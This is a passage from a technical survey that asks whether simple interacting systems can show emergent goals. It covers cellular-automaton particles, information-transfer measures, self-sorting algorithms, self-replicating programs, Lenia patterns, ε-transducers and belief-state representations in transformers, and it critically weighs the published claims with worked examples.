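| checkerboard | 0s | −3 |

These speeds are enough to work out a simple case. Suppose the ring has settled into a block of 60 0s followed by a block of 89 1s, and treat each boundary as a point. A checkerboard opens where the 0s meet the 1s and spreads in both directions at one cell per step. After 60 steps it has covered all the 0s and reaches the stationary boundary on their far side. The collision produces a fast boundary that fills the checkerboard with 1s at three cells per step. The checkerboard's other edge is then 120 cells ahead and moving away at one cell per step, so the fast boundary catches it after another 60 steps. At step 120 every cell is 1, which is the right answer. The smaller block disappeared because the checkerboard crossed it sooner, and no cell had to count anything.

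Particles can also combine information. Suppose a row contains 30 0s followed by 42 1s, with additional 1s to the left and additional 0s to the right. The checkerboard reaches the stationary boundary on the left after 30 steps and the one on the right after 42. Each collision sends a fast boundary inwards, and these two meet at step 48 to form a new stationary boundary. The original 72 cells now contain 54 1s and 18 0s, so the 1s have gained 12 cells, which equals their initial lead. The new boundary's position depends on which block was longer and by how much, and it affects later collisions with particles from farther away.

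To test this account, Crutchfield and colleagues built a model containing only particles, with their starting frequencies, speeds and collision products. It predicted an accuracy of 0.775 for the best rule, which matched the measured value. Among five of the rule's ancestors, the largest error was for one with a predicted accuracy of 0.747 and a measured accuracy of 0.691. The researchers traced this error to a temporary pattern missing from the model.

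The particle account also explains mistakes. In a second evolved rule, the boundary that cuts off 0s closes in more slowly than the one that cuts off 1s. From one starting row, this rule produced a block of 85 1s and a block of 64 0s. It cut off the larger block first, so the ring ended up full of 0s.

The ancestors also show that a visible structure may not contribute to performance. The checkerboard had appeared by generation 8, but suppressing it there by changing entries in the rule table left fitness and accuracy unchanged. In an ancestor from generation 17, the same change cut accuracy from 0.595 to 0.54. Recordings show the checkerboard in both generations, so finding out when it began to affect accuracy required the intervention.

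Crutchfield and colleagues chose the task and wrote the fitness score themselves, so their analysis explained how an automaton achieved a known goal but did not discover the goal. Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had earlier devised a rule that behaves very much like the best evolved one, but they wanted to study reliable computation and phase transitions. Someone who knew only the particles could not tell which purpose, if any, the rule was meant to serve.

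### Measuring transfer and synergy

Other filters measure information directly. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, use local information transfer, which is how much a neighbour's present value improves the prediction of a cell's next value once the cell's own past is taken into account:

transfer = log₂ [ Pr(next value | own past and neighbour) / Pr(next value | own past) ]

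They applied this to Rule 54, using the last 16 values of each cell as its past. At one point on a right-moving particle, the cell's own past gave its actual next value a probability of 0.25, because the background pattern was likely to continue. Adding the left neighbour, which was already part of the particle, raised the probability to 1, a transfer of about 2 bits. Adding the right neighbour, which was still part of the background, lowered it to 0.13, a transfer of about −0.9 bits. The measure therefore shows the direction in which a particle carries information, which the labels of local causal states alone do not show.

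Lizier and colleagues also studied an evolved majority classifier that works much like the one described above. Information transfer was strongest along its moving boundaries, including those that travel three cells per step. This supports the claim that its particles carry information. To find collisions, the team added up the information that a cell's own past and each neighbour separately gave about the cell's value. Where the total was negative, these sources were misleading when taken separately, as happens when particles collide.

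The amount of information transfer does not reliably indicate how organised a rule is. Transfer from one neighbouring cell averaged 0.19 bits in Rule 22 and only 0.07 bits in Rule 110, yet Lizier and colleagues found no coherent structures in Rule 22. Rupe and Crutchfield showed a domain for Rule 22, with eight local causal states and a period of four in both space and time, but their recording began with the automaton already in that domain. A rule may therefore have hidden order even if a filter shows none from random starts. Lizier and colleagues state that their method is not meant to determine what an automaton is computing.

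Another problem is choosing the scale at which to describe a system. A coarse-graining merges many detailed states into one, for instance by treating a patch of Life cells as a single unit. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, proposes a way to tell good coarse-grainings from bad ones. The analyst groups some cells into units, fixes the values of others as starting conditions and averages over the rest. The units then form a coarser automaton.

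Balduzzi scores this automaton with two quantities. Effective information measures how far an output narrows down the inputs that could have caused it. For a deterministic mechanism it is

effective information = log₂ (number of possible inputs / number of inputs that give this output)

Excess information is the effective information of the whole system minus the combined effective information of its two parts, with the system divided so that the parts come closest to accounting for the whole. It measures synergy, the information that several parts carry together but none carries alone.

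Under the hat rule, for example, a student's two neighbours can have four combinations of hats, and two of these lead her to wear one, so her hat carries log₂(4/2) = 1 bit of effective information. Knowing whether one neighbour is wearing a hat doesn't help predict whether she will, because the other neighbour is equally likely to be wearing one or not. The parts therefore contribute 0 bits, and the excess information is 1 bit. If two students each copied a different classmate, their hats together would carry 2 bits, but the two parts would carry 1 bit each, leaving no excess.

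Balduzzi reports that excess information distinguishes gliders from blank patches of the Life grid, which matches most people's intuition about where something interesting is happening. But a high score is not evidence of a goal, since a student following the hat rule also gets one. The calculation also assumes that the analyst can impose inputs on the system or already knows its rule. An analyst with only a recording would first have to infer how each part responds.

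### Reasoning forward from the rule

The methods that use recordings all infer structure from behaviour. Pita (2026), in *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata*, instead tries to derive the structure from the rule, without running the automaton.

The first step is to find the shortest conditions that determine a cell's next value. Under Rule 18, a cell that is now 1 becomes 0 whatever its neighbours are, and a cell whose neighbours match becomes 0 whatever its own value is. Determining that a cell becomes 1 requires the values of all three cells in its neighbourhood. Adjacent cells have overlapping neighbourhoods, so Pita checks whether their shortest conditions rely on the same shared cell. The pair is coupled if they do and decoupled if they cannot. The answer depends on only four cells in a row, so there are just 16 cases to check.

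Rule 18 has five decoupled cases, while Rule 30, which looks just as random and has no known domain, has none. Pita also chained the conditions along a row and found a repeating sequence for Rule 18 that leaves every other cell free. Rule 30 has no such sequence. Pita used the Rule 18 sequence to derive the domain that Hanson and Crutchfield had found.

Pita then examined all 256 rules, which reduce to 88 classes when mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 count as the same. The number of decoupled cases in a rule correlated strongly (0.89) with the share of decoupled pairs in simulations from 50 random starts. The two numbers are linked by definition, which makes the correlation less impressive. The share of decoupled pairs is how often the decoupled cases occur, so a rule with no such cases must score zero and a rule with all 16 must score 100%.

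Decoupling is also an unreliable marker of domains. In Rule 18, the five decoupled cases are 0000 and the four with 11 in the middle. In the domain, 0000 occurs at only about a quarter of positions and 11 never occurs, so most adjacent pairs there are coupled. The pair 11 is instead the narrowest form of a particle. Rule 110 has a domain and particles but no decoupled cases. Pita notes that the method reads one row at a time, so it cannot detect the two-step alternation in Rule 54. The method explains one domain well, but it cannot yet replace methods that start from recordings.

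### What a particle is evidence of

Finding a particle justifies the claim that something localised persists and carries information from one place to another. The same filtering procedure finds particles in both Rule 18 and the evolved classifier. Those in Rule 18 carry the location of a slip in the background, and nobody has given that information a use, while those in the classifier carry the result of a comparison between two blocks.

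Gliders in the Game of Life are particles too, moving across a blank domain. People who build computers in Life use gliders as signals because they keep their shape and travel predictably. A glider that emerges from random debris has the same five cells and moves the same way as one carrying a bit between two logic gates.

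## Can simple interacting algorithms act as if they had a goal nobody gave them?

The evolved majority classifiers did what researchers had scored them on. A system that pursued an outcome that was not written into its rules and that nobody had selected for would be more surprising. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) report signs of this in sorting algorithms in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*.

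Zhang and colleagues took their inspiration from biology. Tadpoles with scrambled facial features move them into the right places as they turn into frogs, but biologists can always suspect that some undiscovered mechanism guides the process. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model in which no such mechanism could go unnoticed. They use "goal" to mean only a target state that a system can often reach despite obstacles, which is close to Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

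### Numbers that sort themselves

A conventional sorting program inspects a list and moves the items around. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers, which they call cells, its own copy of a sorting rule and ran all the copies in parallel. They adapted three standard rules:

- **Bubble sort:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
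- **Insertion sort:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- **Selection sort:** each cell has a target position, which starts at the far left. The cell swaps with whichever cell is there if it is the smaller of the two. Otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

They also "froze" some cells to imitate damage. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is.

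No rule includes a step to check whether a swap worked or whether the row as a whole is becoming more orderly. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the rules open-loop, meaning that they use no feedback. That is true for the row as a whole, but each bubble-sort cell does use local feedback, because it keeps comparing itself with its neighbours and moving until they are in order.

All three rules sorted the row, and when some cells were frozen, they left fewer errors than the conventional versions. Under the bubble rule, a single movable frozen cell caused no errors, because at least one cell in any out-of-order pair of neighbours could still start the swap. The self-sorting row is thus a fairly robust optimizing system, but finding its target doesn't require a detector, since every cell's rule specifies increasing order. The more interesting claims concern two behaviours that the rules don't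 specify.

### Does the row go backwards to get around an obstacle?

Zhang and colleagues call one of these behaviours delayed gratification, meaning temporarily moving away from a goal to get closer to it later. They take the idea from the psychologist William James, who pointed out that Romeo and Juliet will go around a barrier to reach each other, but magnets will not.

To measure progress, they count the cells that are smaller than their left neighbour, a number they call the monotonicity error. Their delayed-gratification index compares each temporary loss of order with the gain that follows it. These are the averages over 100 runs:

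| Frozen cells | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues point out that random movement would also lose ground at times, but it should not do so more often when there are obstacles. They conclude from the rising figures for bubble and insertion sort that these two algorithms backtrack in response to damage.

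Whether the row backtracks at all depends on how one measures order. An alternative is to count every pair of cells, adjacent or not, in which the larger value is on the left. Here is bubble sort on a row of four:

| Row | Monotonicity error | Out-of-order pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the 4 and the 1 raises the monotonicity error from 1 to 2, which looks like a step backwards, but the number of out-of-order pairs falls from 3 to 2. Under the bubble and insertion rules, each swap lowers this count by exactly one, because it corrects one pair of out-of-order neighbours and leaves the relative order of every other pair unchanged.

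The monotonicity error rises whenever the cells on either side of the swapped pair both have values between the two being swapped, as 2 and 3 do here. In a freshly shuffled row, this is true of one in six out-of-order neighbouring pairs (leaving aside those at the ends), because the middle two of any four cells are equally likely to hold any of the six possible pairs of values, and the error rises only if they hold the highest and lowest. Some apparent backtracking should therefore occur even without obstacles, which fits the index of 0.24 with no frozen cells.

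The count of out-of-order pairs is preferable because it equals the smallest number of neighbour swaps that would sort the row, so it measures the distance to the goal in the only moves available. A shuffled row of 100 different numbers has 2,475 out-of-order pairs on average. The published swap counts are close to that, averaging 2,448.8 for bubble sort and 2,482.8 for insertion sort.

Frozen cells can prevent a swap but cannot cause a wrong one. Under the bubble rule, an immovable frozen cell is in fact a wall that nothing can go around, because cells move only by changing places with a neighbour. Each side sorts itself separately and then stops. Suppose the 4 is frozen in this final row:

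```
3 6 7 [4] 1 2 5
```

The monotonicity error is only 2, though 12 of the 21 pairs are out of order. Zhang and colleagues measured an average final error of 1.91 with one immovable frozen cell, which is about what this picture predicts. A row can therefore score low on their measure while stuck far from sorted order.

Selection sort lets a cell jump over a frozen one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate delayed gratification with a cell that cannot take the third position and takes the fourth instead. But a jump that puts the smaller value on the left still lowers the number of out-of-order pairs by at least one. Selection sort is also the rule whose delayed gratification index did not follow the number of frozen cells.

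The increase from 0.24 to 0.37 may come from frozen cells changing the order in which the other swaps happen. The conventional versions of bubble and insertion sort showed the same trend, so the increase does not depend on cells acting on their own.

In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston advised the other two to look for an energy function that sorting always lowers. Off the cuff, he suggested the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. That doesn't quite work, because the swap from 3 4 1 2 to 3 1 4 2 raises the sum from 11 to 17. Sorting by the bubble and insertion rules does always lower the number of out-of-order pairs, which makes the sorting row look much like Flint's ball rolling into a valley. Friston was sympathetic to the project but treated talk of goals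 as an optional way to describe such a process. He said the mechanics acquires "a teleology in conversation, but only in conversation", where teleology means explanation by purpose.

### Do similar cells seek each other out?

Zhang and colleagues saw the other surprising behaviour when they mixed cells that followed different rules. They assigned the rules at random, and no cell could detect which rule it or its neighbours were following. The mixed rows still sorted themselves completely, and during the sorting, cells with the same rule tended to gather side by side.

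The measure of clustering is the chance that a cell's neighbour follows the same rule. It starts at about 0.5 for a mix of two rules and returns there at the end, because the final order depends only on the numbers. As a control, the team also ran rows in which the two supposed types followed identical rules:

| Mix | Peak clustering | Peak in control | When the peak came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% of the way through |
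| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

The controls are above 0.5, probably because the peak is the highest point of a fluctuating quantity. The fair baseline is therefore the control, and the excess over it is between 0.04 and 0.12. Zhang and colleagues report that this excess is statistically significant.

Cells with the same rule may cluster simply because some rules are faster than others. Selection sort took only 1,095.5 swaps on average, less than half as many as the other two rules. Cells with the faster rule may reach their part of the row first and stay together there until the slower cells arrive and separate them.

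To test this, the team used ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, so that equal numbers could stay grouped by sorting rule even in a fully sorted row. Clustering lasted to the end in the two mixes that included selection sort, with final values of 0.65 and 0.70. In the mix of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked 13% of the way through. These results support the explanation but don't account for the small excess in the bubble and insertion mix.

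Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that the clustering may "aim for" a specific value such as 0.69. In the discussion with Friston, Levin compared the clustering to a hidden motivation and said that it rises higher once sorting no longer pulls the groups apart. The published peaks do not consistently show this increase. With repeated numbers, the peaks were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.71, which were lower than those without repeats in two of the three mixes.

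A stable final value is also weak evidence of an aim. When one type of cell sorted upwards and the other downwards, the three mixes settled with 42.5%, 73.7% and 38.3% of cells in increasing order. Neither type's rule is designed to produce such a state, and the row stays there only because the two types' opposing moves balance. To show that cells pursue clustering, an experimenter would at least have to break up the clusters and see whether they re-form for some reason other than a difference in speed.

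Critics have mostly replied outside academic journals. In the podcast episode *Ep 259*, Hall (2026) accuses Levin of a bait and switch. In an online forum post prompted by Hall's critique, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim objects that an algorithm is no longer the same once each number acts independently, and that models made of many such actors are well known for producing unexpected patterns. This is a reasonable objection to the claim about clustering, which requires separate actors, but it does not explain the delayed-gratification results, because conventional sorting produced those too.

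Zhang and colleagues accept that everything in the row follows from its rules and that there is "no magic" in it. They argue that it is easier to explain a behaviour afterwards than to predict it, and that underestimating a system's abilities can be as serious a mistake as overestimating them. Both points are good reasons to experiment on systems that seem fully understood. But the experiments provide strong evidence for only one goal, sorting, which the researchers wrote into every cell. Nobody designed or selected for the clustering, and so far nothing shows that the cells pursue it.

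### Programs that began to copy themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) also removed the target. They filled a digital "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. These move two heads along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or control loops.

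In each round, the system joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs each pair as a single program, then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup without scoring them. Instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One of them was a loop that copied one byte at a time into its partner, with one head moving right and the other left. This reverses the copy, but the replicator is a palindrome, so the reversed version works just as well.

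Agüera y Arcas and colleagues checked whether the replicators had been there from the start. In 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds, replicators took over three times. When the team planted one handwritten replicator in the soup, replicators took over in 22% of runs of that length. A takeover within 128 rounds was therefore possible, but random soups rarely contained a replicator capable of one. Switching off random mutation made little difference to the longer runs. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

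*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, revises that conclusion. The earlier study detected replicators by how well the soup could be compressed, which reveals a takeover but not a replicator that appears and dies out. The newer detector tests one program at a time. It runs the program next to random bytes, takes the resulting copy, runs that next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations. It repeats this chain several times, and the program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come through consistently.

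With this detector, the team could compare the soup with plain random sampling:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before finding a replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

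The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program length apart, ready for copying. Sampling whole new programs changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation. Even when they changed only one byte in 200 at a time, they needed only 1.9 million tests to find a replicator with the best mixture of bytes, so interaction is not an especially good way to find replicators.

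It is, however, what spreads them. In another experiment, the team cancelled any interaction that built too elaborately on previously copied pieces. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

A replicator is like a goal-directed system in one respect, since it produces the same outcome next to many different partners. The detector tests for this, but it can give false positives. Knierim and colleagues describe a program of mostly alternating bytes that shifts itself two places with each copy. The copy matches the original in 56 of 64 positions, but the program will eventually destroy its own copying code. Even a real replicator may be overwritten when it is the second program in a pair, because its partner runs first.

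Nobody scored the programs, but the researchers did choose a language with instructions for copying bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, and even a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none on its own. When they planted a replicator, it often took over. Selection began without anyone's help once a program could copy itself, but such a program was likely to arise only in some languages.

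Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, deliberately added selection. They divided 32-byte programs for the Z80, an early microprocessor, among 32 regions, each with a different polynomial. If a program calculated its region's polynomial correctly for three inputs, its chance of interacting rose from 0.3 to 1. The program still had to copy itself, whereas the genetic algorithm that evolved the majority classifiers copied the winners.

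Programs that could both replicate and solve polynomials evolved over a million rounds. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators built around a block-copy instruction later displaced them and had bytes left for task-solving code. When the researchers removed that instruction and similar ones, the programs evolved a longer copying loop. Without the tasks, that replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

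This apparent flexibility in reaching the same outcome by a different route belongs to the evolving population, since no individual program changed its method when its usual one failed. The researchers set the polynomials as goals, whereas copying was necessary for the programs to persist at all.

### Moving patterns that survive collisions

In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns that respond to obstacles as they meet them. They worked in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which cells take graded values instead of being live or dead. At each step, a weighted sum over a cell's surroundings determines how much the cell's value rises or falls. A moving pattern survives by growing at the front while dying at the back, so even a slight disturbance can destroy it. Moving patterns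 already found by hand often died when they hit the team's obstacles.

A pattern in this system has no separate sensors. An obstacle blocks growth where it stands, and the pattern can detect it only through the resulting damage to its shape. Any response must come from the same local rule that applies everywhere else.

The team searched for rules and starting patterns together. Their program chose a target position slightly beyond those already reached and began from settings it had found earlier. It then ran the automaton for 50 steps, compared the result with a disc at the target, and adjusted the settings by gradient descent to reduce the difference. As the targets moved farther away, they entered an area of randomly placed obstacles, so the search selected settings whose patterns could recover from collisions.

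Ten such searches produced 1,600 combinations of settings. Of these, 486 gave moving patterns, and 261 of those patterns survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests. The team also tried 117,000 random combinations, which took about as many simulations as the ten searches. These gave 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the same 95% threshold.

The directed search was therefore much better at finding moving patterns. Among patterns that moved, those from the directed search were no more likely to be robust (54%) than those from random settings (67% of only 30 patterns). But the random patterns were slower, and in a separate experiment, removing the obstacles from the search made its patterns less robust. So robust movement can arise in Lenia without selection, but very rarely.

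The best patterns also withstood conditions not present during the search. They almost always survived among as many as 48 obstacles and kept their shape when cells updated at irregular times, though fast-moving obstacles and strong noise could still destroy them. This robustness is much better evidence of self-maintenance than a Life glider provides, and nobody specified how a damaged pattern should repair itself.

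These results are weaker evidence that a pattern pursues a destination. The target positions came from the search, which built them into the rule and the starting pattern. The robustness tests measured only whether a pattern stayed in one piece, so a pattern that hit an obstacle and changed direction still passed if it stayed intact, wherever it ended up.

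## Does a complete predictive model reveal a goal?

If an analyst had enough recordings of a sorting row or a Lenia pattern to build its complete ε-machine, the machine would give the best possible forecasts but would not contain a goal. Riechers states the rule behind its causal states in AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*: "don't distinguish pasts that don't distinguish themselves for the purpose of prediction". An ε-machine has only symbols, states and transition probabilities, none of which ranks one future above another, whereas the definition of AIXI includes rewards.

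A predictive model can still show where a system tends to end up. A model of the sorting row, for example, would show that shuffled rows become sorted, which meets one of Flint's two requirements for an optimizing system. The other is that the tendency survives disturbances, and a recording of an undisturbed system contains little evidence about that.

### A follower and a clock

Imagine a target that alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Next to it is a follower, a device that always copies the target's current value. In a second set-up, a clock takes the follower's place. The clock has no connection to the target and alternates by itself, but it happens to have started in step. Both set-ups produce this recording:

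```
target              0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1
follower or clock   0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1
```

If each column counts as one symbol, both recordings also have the same ε-machine:

```
from A:  emit 00 with probability 1 and go to B
from B:  emit 11 with probability 1 and go to A
```

Like any alternating string, this process has a statistical complexity of 1 bit and an entropy rate of zero. A longer recording would not distinguish the two set-ups, because they would still match at every step.

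An intervention separates them at once. If someone holds the target at 0, the follower stays at 0 and the clock keeps alternating.

Other devices fit the original recording too. Consider an avoider, which outputs the opposite of the target's previous value. While the target alternates, the opposite of its previous value is always its current value, so the avoider looks like a perfect copier. Here is what each device does if the target has just been at 1 and someone then holds it at 0:

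| Device | Output while the target alternates | Output while the target stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Clock | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Avoider | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 |

The recording is therefore equally good evidence for matching the target, ignoring it, and doing the opposite of what it last did. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* likewise points out that infinitely many mechanisms would turn the even process into a golden mean process with the 0s and 1s swapped.

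A less regular target would have made the passive recording more useful. If the target followed fair coin flips, the clock and the avoider would each match it only about half the time, and each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it for 20 steps in a row. But even a perfect match with a random target would not prove that the device was copying it, because both the device and the target might be copying a third thing that nobody recorded. Holding the target still would settle this, but an observer inside the system may not be able to do that.

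### Predicting the output for every input

The ε-transducer is a predictive model designed for this problem. It treats one variable as an input and another as an output, and its causal states are classes of joint pasts, which include both. Two joint pasts belong together if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs:

past A ~ past B if and only if Pr(future outputs | future inputs, past A) = Pr(future outputs | future inputs, past B)

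For states *i* and *j*, an input *x* and an output *y*, the transition probability is

T⁽ʸ|ˣ⁾ᵢⱼ = Pr(the output is *y* and the next state is *j* | the current state is *i* and the input is *x*)

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* proves that these states are optimal and unique in the same sense as those of an ε-machine. The three devices have different ε-transducers:

```
follower   one state:  output the input

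clock      state A:    output 0 and go to B, whatever the input
           state B:    output 1 and go to A, whatever the input

avoider    state A:    output 0; go to B on input 0, stay on input 1
           state B:    output 1; stay on input 0, go to A on input 1
```

The follower needs no memory, so the 1 bit in its joint recording comes entirely from the target. The clock and the avoider have two states each, and they pass through those states in the same order while the target alternates. Their transitions differ only when the input is 1 in state A or 0 in state B, and an alternating target never produces either combination. An analyst therefore cannot infer the transducers from the recording, but can write them down from the devices' rules.

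A transducer's complexity depends on its input. With the target held at 0, the avoider settles in state B and its complexity falls to zero, while the clock's stays at 1 bit. This difference is a clue to whether a device's activity comes from inside it or from its surroundings.

However, the follower's transducer also describes a length of wire, which nobody would credit with a goal. The transducer adds a full account of how a device responds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) addresses when it makes sense to treat a system as if it were an agent, considering only its outward behaviour. On that view, a complete ε-transducer contains all the relevant evidence, whereas an ε-machine inferred from a passive recording may omit essential evidence. Even with a complete transducer, the analyst would need a test that distinguishes pursuit of a goal from other responses.

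### Three models of one interaction

When a system also affects its surroundings, there are several things to predict. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, define three separate predictive models:

| Model | What it predicts | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | observations | every possible sequence of future actions |
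| Agent | actions | every possible sequence of future observations |
| Joint | actions and observations together | only those that the interaction really produces |

The environment and agent models are ε-transducers, and the joint model is an ordinary ε-machine. The joint model can be smaller than the environment model, even though it covers both the environment and the agent. Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which the joint model is finite and the environment model is infinite.

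Their environment works like a coin in a closed box. One action, reset, flips the coin again. The other, hold, leaves it as it is. After each action, a sensor reports which side is up, 1 or 0, but it is sometimes wrong. (The numbers below assume that it is wrong 10% of the time.) The agent is a simple controller with three modes:

```
α:  reset, then go to β
β:  hold, then go to γ if the sensor reads 1, or back to α if it reads 0
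γ:  hold, then go back to α
```

The agent model has three causal states, one for each mode, because the mode and the future readings determine everything the controller will do.

The environment model has to cover every sequence of actions, including holding forever. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the coin is on 1 by nine, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, a run of 1s raises the probability that the coin is on 1 to 0.9, then 0.988, then 0.9986. If the controller holds again, the probability of another 1 is 0.82, then 0.890, then 0.899. This probability keeps rising toward 0.9 without reaching it, so each additional 1 produces a new forecast and requires its own causal state. The model therefore has infinitely many states.

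The real controller never holds more than twice in a row, so only five situations arise:

| Controller's mode | Recent readings | Probability that the coin is on 1 | Next action | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | irrelevant | irrelevant | reset | 0.5 |
| β | 1 | 0.9 | hold | 0.82 |
| β | 0 | 0.1 | hold | 0.18 |
| γ | 1, 1 | 0.988 | hold | 0.890 |
| γ | 0, 1 | 0.5 | hold | 0.5 |

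These are the five causal states of the joint model that an analyst would infer from a passive recording. The model doesn't show what would happen if the controller held three times in a row. If the box flipped the coin on every third consecutive hold, the recording would have the same statistics.

Baltieri and colleagues prove more generally that the joint model determines an environment model restricted to actions the agent might take at each point. In the coin example, this restricted model has the five states above and a sixth that stands for "this action never happens here". The joint model does not in general determine the unrestricted environment model.

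The same recording reveals much more about the controller. Because the sensor makes errors, every sequence of readings is possible, and a long enough recording would show how the controller responds to any of them. The follower's recording lacked this variety because its target only ever alternated. A passive recording shows only how each side responds to what the other does, so how much it reveals about one side depends on how varied the other side's behaviour is.

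Even a complete agent model does not show whether the system has a goal. The controller holds for longer after a reading of 1, so an observer might say that it is trying to keep the coin on 1. Baltieri and colleagues gave it no such objective and wrote it to show that the models can have different numbers of states. Its three-state model is the same whether or not the observer attributes that goal to it.

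### Labels that an undesigned system lacks

The three models also depend on a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, which Baltieri and colleagues take as already labelled. A Life board has no such labels, so a detector would have to identify both sets itself.

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* suggests trying every way to divide the recorded variables into inputs and outputs, building an ε-transducer for each, and choosing among them by simplicity or prior knowledge. Even a row of 20 cells can be divided in more than a million ways.

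Finding a workable division into agent and environment is also weak evidence of an agent. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any joint process of two variables can be written as two transducers in a loop, each taking the other's output as its input. An analyst can therefore describe any pair of variables, including the target and the clock, as an agent and its environment.

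Some divisions, however, let an observer track the system with fewer probabilities than others. Suppose one part has three hidden states and the other has nine. Tracking all 27 combinations takes 26 probabilities, because the last follows from the rest. If the observer can track the two parts separately, 2 + 8 = 10 are enough. A reduction this large is evidence that the system has parts, although two unconnected coins can also be tracked separately with fewer probabilities. Whether the system would still be judged an agent under a different division is a separate question.

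### Belief states in neural networks

Predictive models are still a good place to start a search. They expose particles, memory and information flow, which helps an analyst decide which parts of a system to disturb first.

Researchers have also used the same theory to find structure that nobody deliberately put there. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, learn by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to improve their predictions, and nobody decides what most of those numbers will represent. One hypothesis from computational mechanics is that a good predictor should come to represent belief states.

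A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to a process's hidden states, given the symbols so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of transition probabilities for the symbol *x*, then Bayes' rule gives the next belief state as

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

In the even process, for example, an observer who has seen nothing gives state E a probability of 2/3. Seeing a 1 changes this to 1/2, and a second 1 changes it back to 2/3. The probability keeps alternating until the first 0, which makes E certain.

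Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states of this process form a fractal there. The team recorded 64 numbers from the network's last layer for each input and fitted a linear formula to convert them into the correct belief state. The converted points reproduced the fractal.

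Such a formula might have created the pattern by itself, so the team tried matching the inputs with the wrong belief states. The points then collapsed to the middle of the triangle. A formula fitted to only 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%.

The team also trained a network on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Distances between belief states were closely related to distances between their representations in the network (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Distances between next-symbol predictions were much less closely related to those between representations (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information about later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one. That information was spread across several layers, and an analyst who examined only one layer would have missed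 it.

These are strong results, but Shai and colleagues already knew the hidden process, so they could calculate the right answer before looking for it. They also did not test whether the network used these representations to update its predictions.

Later work has partly filled both gaps. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when a process consists of separate parts, transformers represent the parts separately even if they have room to represent every combination. Ehrlich and colleagues found the same for two transducers that influence each other. They then replaced the network's representation of one transducer with the representation from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and the correct ones for the substituted belief, so the representation affects the output. The intervention did not work well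 for every process they tried.

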